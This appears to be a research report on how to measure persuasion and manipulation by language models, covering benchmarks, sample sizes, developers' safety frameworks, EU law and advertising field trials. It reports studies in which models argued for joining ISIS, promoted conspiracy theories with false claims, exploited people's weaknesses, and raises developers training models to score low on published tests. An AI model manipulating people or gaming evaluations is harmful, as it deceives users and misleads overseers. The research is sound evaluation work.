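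However, each model in this comparison was persuading a copy of itself, so Llama may have used scarcity unusually well or been unusually easy to influence with it. A model's ability to persuade can differ considerably from its ability to resist persuasion. *AREG*, by Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, reports a correlation of only 0.33 between the two in a game where models try to get money from each other. It also reports that making requests in small steps, which resembles Cialdini's principle of commitment, worked better than asking once.

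### What "human-validated" can mean

Researchers can compare an automated score with human responses in three ways, which give increasingly strong evidence about persuasion:

- Agreement on the label: people agree that a message uses authority, or that a persuadee sounds convinced.
- Preference: people choose the higher-scoring message over another.
- Change: people who receive the higher-scoring message change their beliefs or behaviour more.

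Bozdag and colleagues checked the persuadee's self-reports by having human annotators read 125 conversations and judge whether the persuadee agreed with the claim, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the self-reports 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. This is reasonable evidence that the persuadee's rating fits what it wrote, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have convinced a person.

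To measure change, researchers need to record people's opinions or actions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments that did so with samples representative of the US population by gender, race and age. AI-written messages slightly shifted support for policies such as an assault weapons ban, about as much as messages written by ordinary people did.

| Test | Who or what responds to the model | Comparison with people |
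|---|---|---|
| PersuasionBench and PersuasionArena (Singh and colleagues) | A judge model trained on tweets | Real likes, which are closest to preference |
| Persuasive language (Pauli and colleagues) | A model trained on human judgements | Agreement on which text sounds more persuasive |
| *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag and colleagues) | A simulated persuadee | Agreement on the persuadee's stated view |
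| PersuasiveToM (Yu and colleagues) | Nobody, since the model answers questions | People's answers to the same questions |
| *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* | A simulated persuadee | None in the main experiments |

None of the five rates a model by how much its own messages change people's minds. Some indirect evidence suggests that simulated persuadees can replace people. Bozdag and colleagues' test ranked three Claude models in the same order as an earlier study in which people rated their opinions before and after reading the models' arguments. But a random ranking of three models would match one time in six.

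Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude from the wider evidence that methods that score arguments agree strongly with people, but that agreement is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Rankings also depend partly on the choice of simulated persuadee. When the team replaced a GPT persuadee with a Claude one in two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83.

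According to research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Upgrading the model being persuaded could therefore lower every score even if the persuaders stayed the same. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) proposes a personalised simulation because different things persuade different people. This could make the simulated audience more varied, but researchers would still have to check its responses against those of real people.

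### How much results with people vary

A score still depends on the setting when it comes from tests on people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI and human persuaders directly. It used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. The twelve results averaged close to zero, at 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

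The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, with an estimated 76% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflecting real differences between studies. I² does not measure how large those differences were, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the twelve results had equal weight, the true difference between AI and people would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across settings. In a new setting, the difference might range from about 0.2 in favor of people to almost 0.3 in favor of AI.

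The researchers tested whether the variation between studies could be explained by the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. No factor was significant on its own. Together, the three explained 82% of the variation, but that analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve results, so it could fit well by chance. The comparison between models also changed with the factors included. GPT-3 models did slightly worse than GPT-4 models when the researchers looked at the model alone, but significantly better once they included the other factors.

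Two of the twelve results also came from ratings of how effective a message seemed, not from measured changes in opinion. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to current models. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and several co-authors, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. A benchmark should therefore report separate results for each setting and date.

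### How many people a test would need

To test one of the four principles, a good design would have each model write pairs of messages on, say, ten topics. Both messages in a pair would contain the same facts and be about equally long, but only one would use the principle. The other would use none of the four, so the plain messages would form an information-only arm. Readers would choose between the two messages, and the model's score for that principle would be the share who chose the message that used it.

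Suppose that people prefer the authority version 60% of the time for one model and 55% of the time for another. To tell the models apart, researchers would need this many people for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Ten models and four principles make forty groups, so the full test would need about 61,000 people if each judged one pair. Ten models also give 45 comparisons for each principle, or 180 in all. Even if the models were equally good, about nine of these would look significant by chance, so researchers would need to correct for that or recruit more people.

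This test would still measure preference. To measure changed opinions, researchers would show each person one message and ask for a rating from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation is 25, they would need about 2,450 people per group to detect a 2-point difference between two groups. Testing whether authority raises ratings by 2 points more for one model's messages than for another's would take about 4,900 people in each of four groups, because it compares two differences.

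Each model would have one information-only version and four versions that each use a principle, so ten models would need fifty groups and about 245,000 people. A further group would see no message. Asking people for their opinion before the message as well as after it would reduce the number needed for the fifty groups to about 88,000, if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.8.

### Why each model must write many messages

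The figures above assume that every reader provides new information about the model. But if all readers see the same advertisement, their answers partly reflect its particular picture and wording. The intraclass correlation measures how similar answers to the same advertisement are. It is 0 if the choice of advertisement makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the answers.

To allow for this similarity, researchers must divide the sample size by the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m readers per advertisement and an intraclass correlation of ρ. If 200 people judge one advertisement and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The 200 judgments then provide only as much evidence about how well the model writes advertisements in general as about 18 independent judgments would.

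Recruiting more people would hardly help. A million readers of the same advertisement would give an effective sample of about 20, because the effective sample cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ were 0.01 instead of the assumed 0.05, the 200 people would still give an effective sample of only about 67. The advertising experiment had this problem because it used only one pair per appeal.

Using more messages would solve most of the problem. If 1,530 people judged 153 pairs, with ten readers for each pair, the design effect would fall to 1.45 and the sample would be as precise as one of about 1,055 independent responses. Restoring the intended precision would take about 2,220 people and 222 pairs. An AI model could write a new pair for every reader at little cost. Checking that each message used the right principle and did not invent any facts would be harder.

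The test must also cover a range of topics, since a thousand advertisements for phones are evidence only about phones. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* shows that a large study of this kind is feasible. In its 2024 experiment, 24 models wrote 720 messages on ten political issues, or 30 per model. Each of 25,982 American adults read an AI message, a human message or no message, and the researchers compared the opinions of the AI group with those of the other two.

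According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, the larger models' advantage in that study mostly disappeared after the researchers accounted for basic requirements such as staying on topic. A test of the principles should therefore also record whether each message followed the prompt. Otherwise, a model might get a low score for authority because it wrote about the wrong subject.

### Using simulated readers to save money

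At one dollar per participant, the preference test would cost about $61,000 in payments. A large AI company could easily afford that before a release, but a university group might not be able to, especially if it had to repeat the test for every new model. Automated tests with simulated readers would be much cheaper.

Researchers could use an automated test and a human study together, running the automated test on every version of a model and the smaller human study on some of its messages. The better the simulated responses predict the human ones, the fewer people the study would need. Adjusting for the simulated responses could reduce that number by about a quarter if their correlation with the human responses were 0.5, and by about four-fifths if it were 0.9.

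Researchers would have to keep checking that correlation. A simulated reader that responded like people to last year's models might not be persuaded by a new style of argument that persuades people. That mistake would matter most with an unusually persuasive model, so the human study should always include messages from the newest models.

### Whether developers could train for the test

A public test is easy for others to check, but developers can also train models on it. Singh and colleagues showed how effective this can be by training a 13-billion-parameter model on their tweet data. It picked the more popular tweet 77% of the time for companies it had not seen in training, while GPT-4o, given ten examples, scored about 62%. The trained model had evidently learned something general about which tweets people like.

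Its success at writing tweets is harder to interpret, because the judge model was trained on the same data. The trained model may have written better tweets, or it may have learned what the judge scored highly. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* has a similar problem, because its listener was also an AI model. Training on data from 3,000 false claims raised Llama's success with conformity from 21% to 29%, but such training could make a model better at convincing one simulated listener without making it more persuasive to people.

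A company that wants to appear safe has the opposite incentive, and could train its model to refuse or write dull messages whenever a request resembles the published test. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of these, where a model tries to make its partner say a secret word without the partner noticing, it refused every game. Nothing indicates that Anthropic trained it on these tests, and its refusals may be a sign of good safety training. But a developer that trained its model for the tests could get the same low scores.

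Researchers could publish their methods and old topics but keep the current topics secret and replace them regularly. They would also need to vary the wording of the requests, since a model might recognise the format even when the topic is new. An independent laboratory could use the secret topics to check the results. If a model used the principles much less on the published topics than on equally difficult secret ones, its developer may have trained it for the test.

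## Persuasion, manipulation and dangerous capability

Even a reproducible score that predicted how many people a model would persuade would not show how dangerous the model is. A model that persuades smokers to quit would score the same as an equally persuasive one that talks pensioners out of their savings. To measure danger, the score would also have to distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, harmful results from harmless ones, and what a model can do from what it will agree to do.

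### Kinds of influence

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's control over a decision or make the decision worse. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it uses threats or other pressure that people cannot realistically resist.

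A man selling burglar alarms uses rational persuasion if he shows a customer the burglary figures for her street. He manipulates her if he describes at length how her daughter might wake to find a stranger in the room, even if every word is true. He deceives her if he invents a burglary next door, and coerces her if he threatens to break her window.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, one of El-Sayed's co-authors, and others have argued that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Michael Klenk objects that it need not be hidden. A mother who says "after all I've done for you" is using her tactic openly. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reasoning by working outside a person's awareness from influence that counters reasoning by stirring up a feeling the person notices but acts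 on against their better judgement. The difference affects scoring, because a coder can usually spot a guilt trip in a transcript but may find no trace of influence that the person influenced never noticed.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process, where people lose some control over their own decisions whatever happens next, from harm in the outcome, such as losing money or getting hurt. Honest persuasion can have a harmful outcome, as when good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal and the child turns out to be allergic to it. Manipulation can also have a good outcome. For example, a fitness coach who shames a client about his body may leave him healthier, though most philosophers would still fault the coach for the shaming.

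### True and false versions of the same appeal

Each of the four principles can inform people or mislead them in exactly the same words.

| Principle | Message | It informs if | It misleads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "A cardiologist recommends this monitor" | A cardiologist tested it and recommends it | The model made her up |
| Social proof | "Most of your neighbours have had a flu jab" | The local clinic's records show this | Nobody has counted |
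| Scarcity | "This price ends at midnight" | The price rises at midnight | The countdown restarts for every visitor |
| Commitment | "You said you wanted to save £100 a month" | The user said so | The user only asked whether it was possible |

Coders who see only the message would give true and false versions of an appeal the same label. A model that correctly cites three medical bodies in an answer about vaccines would look more dangerous than one that cites one invented doctor.

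Some appeals are accurate but still misleading. A cardiologist cited in support of a product may be real but work for its manufacturer. A company can create a real shortage by making too few of its products. A user may have stated a savings goal only because a chatbot prompted them to, so that it could sell them an investment later. Checking only whether each sentence is true would not catch these problems.

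The advertising experiment by Meguellati and colleagues cannot show whether AI models choose true appeals over false ones. The advertised product, the Xphone, did not exist, so any claim that experts had endorsed it or that many people had bought it would be false. The same problem affects any test in which models advertise an imaginary product without being given facts about it.

Test designers could help coders tell true appeals from false ones by giving the model a fact sheet. If the sheet says that ten thousand phones are in stock and the model writes "only a few left", the coder knows that the appeal is false. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a similar method in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, giving the persuading model facts, hidden from the other party, about its real aims or a product's true quality. Researchers could then report true and false appeals separately, which would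 be much more informative about a model's honesty than a single total.

### Whether true appeals are always fair

In an interview described in 97th Floor's *What Most Marketers Get Wrong About Influence* (2026), Cialdini said that a persuader who points to a principle "truly present in the situation" is acting ethically, because "You haven't fooled anybody." He also described a large training programme in which managers got better results from principles that were already present than from manufactured ones, although the article gives no figures.

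There is a good case that honest appeals to authority or scarcity are not manipulative. Nobody can check everything, and following a real expert's advice is often wiser than working out the answer alone. Keeping quiet about a real deadline could do a customer more harm than mentioning it. El-Sayed and colleagues define exploiting a mental shortcut as manipulation only if it is also likely to damage the person's decision-making, and a relevant expert's honest advice usually improves it.

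But true appeals can also take the place of reasoning. In the same interview, Cialdini said that McDonald's restaurants in Colombia and Brazil gave some families a balloon for each child on the way in and others on the way out. Families who got the balloons on the way in spent 25% more on food. This use of reciprocity passes Cialdini's test because the gift was real, but the gift was not a reason to buy more food. Cialdini also said that limiting the number of items works better than setting a time limit, because people can put off a decision until a deadline, but somebody else could take the last item at any moment. A real shortage therefore works partly by leaving people less time to think.

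The mock trial that Rhoads and Cialdini describe raises the same doubt about authority, because even a witness with real qualifications could sway jurors who did not understand his evidence.

A fair appeal therefore seems to need to be relevant to the decision as well as true. A cardiologist's recommendation is a reason to trust a blood-pressure monitor. Knowing that only two hotel rooms are left is a reason to decide soon, but it is little help in judging whether the rooms are any good. Coders could record relevance as well as truth, though they would probably agree less often about relevance than about whether a message mentions a shortage.

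### Ability, willingness and use

How dangerous a model is also depends on whether it will try to persuade people of harmful things and whether anyone uses it to do so. Even a mediocre persuader might do damage if it accepts harmful requests and talks to millions of people. Harmful use also requires someone with a motive and a way to reach an audience, and tests of the model alone cannot measure either.

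*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models are willing to attempt persuasion. In its benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, researchers tell a model to convince a simulated user of a statement the user mostly disbelieves. An AI judge then decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The statements range from harmless opinions (cake is better than pie at celebrations) to conspiracy theories and calls for violence.

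Many models often tried to persuade users on harmful topics. When a user objected on moral grounds to joining the terrorist group ISIS, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining and suggested that peaceful methods might never be enough. Jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) increased such attempts. The AI judge agreed closely with human annotators.

The user is simulated, so no volunteer has to read an argument for terrorism. But the test counts a weak attempt at persuasion the same as a strong one. The researchers also told Gemini to persuade as if its life depended on it, so the result shows how readily the model follows a harmful instruction, not how often it would try to manipulate people without one.

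PersuSafety, a test by Liu and colleagues, measures whether AI models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and whether they use unethical tactics when they persuade. It has 472 tasks with unethical goals, such as financial scams, and 100 with neutral ones. Liu and colleagues asked eight models to persuade a simulated person. When a model did not refuse, an AI judge rated its use of fifteen unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). People checked a sample of these ratings and found 92.6% of the sample accurate.

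Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, more than any other model, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. A test that measured only refusals would have ranked it safest. The comparison of tactics is less certain, because each model was rated only on the tasks it accepted, and Claude may have accepted an unusual selection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it rated its own conversations. All eight models are now old, but refusals and tactics would need separate scores even if the rankings were different.

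Models also adapted their tactics when given information about a person's weaknesses, such as anxiety or a dislike of conflict, even when the goal was neutral. Counting uses of Cialdini's principles would not capture this, because the same deadline puts far more pressure on an anxious person than on a calm one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested models' ability and willingness to persuade people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the model to lie.

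In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. In the second, the standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. There was no control group, but the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the gap between the two groups must come from what the model argued. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false. GPT-4o would therefore get about the same score for persuasive power whether it was correcting false beliefs or spreading them.

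People did not seem to notice they were getting worse information. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who heard the case against. They also said they had learned more new information. This may be partly because the model agreed with an idea they already found plausible.

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a conspiracy, 5.9% of its claims were false, down from 22.8%, and belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective as before.

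The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against it once it began to set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its previous effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For instance, a model might point out that a government once lied about a secret programme and leave out all the evidence against the theory. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, or an appeal to authority that correctly names a cardiologist but omits who pays her.

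The fourth experiment compared four newer models, each with its normal safeguards in place. The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy.

| Model | Argued for the conspiracy | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
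| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

The change in people's belief depended most on whether the model was willing to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite instructions to argue for it, and belief fell. Among the three models that mostly complied, the share of false claims did not predict how much belief changed. Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, though three models are too few to show a pattern. Evaluations should therefore score a model's dishonesty separately from its power to mislead.

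Changes in belief may also overstate how far a false idea would spread. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of a conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points when the models argued against it. When the models argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points for any model, and no increase was statistically significant. All the participants started out undecided, and a second conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below its starting level. Committed sceptics, or people who never hear a correction, might respond differently.

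### Where developers and the law draw the line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, alongside others for weapons and hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory. The company would release a model that reached it only after a review found the remaining risk acceptable, supported by a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is low enough).

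Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a study with 610 people, however, the two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs or behaviour. The researchers concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the framework's threshold. They relied mainly on the study with people because the threshold concerns outcomes. The number of cues alone would have suggested that the danger was growing, although a study of this size could have missed a modest increase in persuasive effect.

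Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the odds of belief change were up to 3.6 times as high among people who talked to the model as among people who did not talk to an AI. The largest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was the same. If 30% of the comparison group changed their belief, about 61% of those who talked to Gemini would have done so. The model card puts this result below the alert threshold, an earlier warning level, but does not give the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders cannot tell how close Gemini 3.1 Pro came. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also treats harmful manipulation as a capability that needs its own assessment.

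In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the first version, the highest level of persuasion was for content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" against their own interests. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other categories. According to The Decoder, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

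In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. His objection is strongest for a model near the old highest level, because almost nobody could resist it and a public-awareness campaign would help little. OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion is easier to defend for the much smaller effects that researchers have measured so far.

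OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation, which it defines mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets capability levels for hacking, weapons and loss of control but not for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has a point, because a test conversation can't reveal a network of fake accounts. However, monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

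Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues had nearly the same conditions. Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, which is close to the targeting of weaknesses that Liu and colleagues observed.

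The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its definition of harmful manipulation focuses on influence over large populations or important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to evaluating those models for this risk with valid and reproducible methods, and to monitoring them after release.

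| Rule | Evidence needed | What a score based on the principles could add |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Large changes in belief and behaviour that could lead to severe harm | Clues to why a model changed people's minds, once a study with people has shown that it did |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Signs of influence operations and similar campaigns, mostly after release | Labels that help investigators sort suspicious messages |
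| Article 5 of the AI Act | A manipulative or deceptive technique, an impaired decision and significant harm | Evidence of false appeals, if the facts are available |
| Code of Practice | Valid and reproducible assessments of large-scale or high-stakes manipulation | A reproducible measure of tactics, but so far without proof that it predicts harm |

A principle-based score could be most useful under Article 5, because false appeals leave evidence. A regulator investigating an AI shopping assistant could compare its countdowns with the shop's prices and its claims of scarcity with the stock records. The regulator would then need to show that the false appeals changed what customers bought, for example by comparing purchases with and without a countdown, and that they caused customers significant harm.

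## The same appeals in field trials of sales, advertising and phishing

Online shops already run A/B tests in which they randomly show some visitors a page with a countdown and the rest a page without one, then compare what the two groups spend. An A/B test like this is a field trial, an experiment on people in their ordinary lives who respond with real clicks, money or actions. Field trials bear on the fourth premise, that a score predicts dangerous influence once a model is in use, because participants can ignore the message, look elsewhere and keep their money.

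### Scarcity, social proof and deadlines in online shops

In 2017 Browne and Swarbrick-Jones analysed about 6,700 A/B tests that shops had run with software from the company Qubit. Their analysis separates the effects of several of the principles. The Korean site PPSS reports that they sorted about 2,600 of the tests into 29 types. According to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, telling visitors that an item was low in stock raised revenue per visit by 2.9% on average, showing what other customers were buying raised it by 2.3%, and deadlines raised it by 1.5%.

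These are relative increases, so their importance depends on how much people bought anyway. Marketing Dive reports that the figures come from more than two billion user journeys and 120 million purchases, or roughly 600 purchases per 10,000 journeys. If the messages raised only the number of purchases, the 2.9% increase from scarcity would mean about 17 more purchases per 10,000 journeys, compared with about 14 from social proof and 9 from deadlines.

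These gains are large compared with the effects of other website changes. InternetRetailing's *Personalisation and optimisation hold key to significant ecommerce growth* reports average revenue changes of −0.2% for new buttons and +0.2% for whole-page redesigns. More than nine in ten of the tests changed revenue by about 1.2% or less in either direction.

The effects in field trials are tiny compared with laboratory results. Barton and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 for scarcity, which by a standard conversion would multiply the odds of buying by about 1.75. If intentions turned fully into purchases, scarcity would raise purchases per 10,000 journeys from 600 to about 1,000, instead of to about 617.

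Although the accounting firm PwC checked the data, Qubit stood to benefit from impressive figures, so the true averages are more likely to be lower than higher. The tests also measured each shop's own revenue over a limited period, and a deadline may only bring forward a purchase that the customer would have made later. The averages do not separate real shortages from invented ones.

*Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* combines a meta-analysis with new experiments and suggests that the benefits of limited-time offers in physical shops may not carry over to websites. The proposed reason is that online shoppers may be quicker to see a deadline as a sales tactic (persuasion knowledge).

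The newer *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices* covers 2,732 A/B tests at 252 companies. It concerns promotions rather than Cialdini's principles, but it shows that an offer's effect depends on when and where shoppers see it. Price offers worked best early in a visit, while delivery offers worked best on product and checkout pages. Scoring a message on its own would miss these differences.

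Asking shoppers what influences them is a poor substitute for such tests. MediaPost's *Ecommerce leaving billions of dollars unclaimed* reports that nearly half of consumers said other shoppers did not affect their decisions, yet social proof was the second most effective technique in Qubit's data. Both results can be true if social proof worked only on the other half, but people may also fail to notice what influences them.

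### Academic studies and trials at scale

Governments have run similar experiments on letters, emails and forms. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials with 23 million people. These included every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that apply behavioural research to public services. They compared the 126 trials with nudge trials published in academic journals.

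In the journal trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4%, which implies a rise from about 26% to about 35%. In the nudge units' trials, the average gain was 1.4 points, or 8.0%, from about 17.5% to about 19%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudges tested.

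The smaller figure, 1.4 points, is good evidence that nudges work. It includes all of the two units' trials, so unlike the near-zero averages from published studies, it does not depend on a disputed correction for publication bias. However, nudges also include reminders and simpler forms, so the figure does not measure the effect of social proof or authority.

An AI model's score on a test checked only against published experiments could therefore greatly overstate the effect the same messages would have in practice. Dividing every effect by six would not fix this, because effects shrink by different amounts for different kinds of message, which could change how the models rank.

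### AI-made advertisements with real audiences

Advertising gives the best field evidence on AI itself, because companies can count clicks on millions of advertisements. The usual measure is the click-through rate, which is how often people click an advertisement when it appears.

The largest randomised trial took place on Facebook, where Meta offers advertisers an AI tool that rewrites their text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a new model for the tool, AdLlama, which they describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a separate model to predict which text would get more clicks, using past cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs with high scores, to train AdLlama to write text that the separate model rated highly.

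For ten weeks in 2024, Jiang and colleagues gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 13%. They also created more versions of their advertisements, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8. Meta shows the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

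Both groups used AI, so the trial doesn't compare AI with people. But it shows that a company can train a model directly on what makes people click. This training doesn't refer to authority or scarcity. AdLlama could learn to use them if they attracted clicks, or it could learn something that no codebook lists.

Four other field studies compared AI with human work:

- Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, used records from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. They compared 4,633 "sibling" advertisements, which the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign, some with AI images and some with human-made ones.
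- Daviet and Nishimura tested images on Instagram for an outdoor-activities company, as INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes. Their system learned from real responses which images drew clicks, and they compared its output with a professional designer's.
- Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, asked 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each working with either another person or an AI agent. They then ran about 2,000 of the results on the social network X.
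- Lee and colleagues compared fully AI-made pictures with experts' pictures, a study summarised in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*.

| Study | Baseline click-through rate | Rate with AI | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (new AI model against older one) | 3.1% | 3.3% | +0.2 points | +6.7% |
| Exner and colleagues, before adjustment | 0.65% | 0.76% | +0.11 points | +17% |
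| INFORMS, first test | 0.65% | 0.98% | +0.33 points | +51% |
| INFORMS, 18 months later | 3.24% | 3.38% | +0.14 points | +4% |
| Ju and Aral | about 0.14% | about 0.14% | about 0 | −1%, not significant |
| NYU Stern | not given | not given | not given | up to +19% |

Even a huge sample can mislead, as the Taboola figures show. The raw gap, based on about 370 million appearances, is far too large to be due to chance. Yet it disappeared when Exner and colleagues compared each AI image only with its siblings, and the estimate then favoured human images slightly, though not significantly. Advertisers had probably used AI more in campaigns that would have attracted clicks anyway. In campaigns aimed at sales, AI images also made no significant difference to the share of clicks that led to a purchase.

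The Instagram results depend heavily on circumstances. The human designer's images had a click-through rate of 0.65% in the first test, while the company's human-made campaign reached 3.24% in the second, which ran during a busy booking season. The difference between those rates is about eight times AI's advantage in the first test. The first test involved only one company and one designer, so the 51% gain is weak evidence of how AI compares with designers in general.

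Attractiveness was a weak predictor of clicks. In the Instagram campaign, an AI system optimised only for beautiful images had a click rate of 0.78%, compared with 0.98% for the system that had learned from people's responses. Ju and Aral had raters judge their advertisements before running them. Images with better ratings did not get significantly more clicks, and each extra point for the text on a seven-point scale was associated with only about 3.5% more. At a click rate of 0.14%, that is half a click more per 10,000 appearances. The Xphone experiment also relied on this kind of judgement.

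AI images and advertisements seem to do worse when people recognise them as AI-made. Exner and colleagues found that AI images beat their human-made counterparts when raters thought the AI images looked human-made, but lost the advantage as they looked more artificial. In Lee and colleagues' field test on Google's advertising network, labelled AI advertisements got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

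### From a percentage to a number of clicks

The number of extra clicks a relative rise produces depends on the baseline click rate. In Meta's trial, 10,000 appearances of an advertisement would produce about 310 clicks with the older model, and a 6.7% rise would bring that to 331, or 21 extra clicks. At the rate on X, the same rise would turn 14 clicks into 15. The 19% rise that NYU Stern reported would mean 59 extra clicks at Meta's baseline and fewer than 3 at X's, so nobody can tell whether it is a large effect without knowing the baseline.

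Field trials also need larger samples when baselines are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7% relative rise, researchers would need about 113,000 appearances of each advertisement at a baseline of 3.1%, and about 2.6 million at 0.14%.

The Xphone results can't be treated in the same way, because participants had to choose one of the two advertisements. In the authority pair, 63% chose the AI advertisement and 37% the human one. The AI advertisement was therefore chosen 70% more often, but this doesn't mean it would get 70% more clicks, since these shares don't measure how many people would have clicked on either one.

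Suppose that 10,000 people see the two advertisements and 6,300 prefer the AI one, but only 200 of the 10,000 would ever click on an advertisement for a phone. The result depends on those 200:

- If they click on whichever advertisement they see, both get 200 clicks and the AI version gains nothing.
- If they click only on the one they prefer and share everyone else's taste, the AI version gets 126 clicks and the human one 74, a gain of 52.
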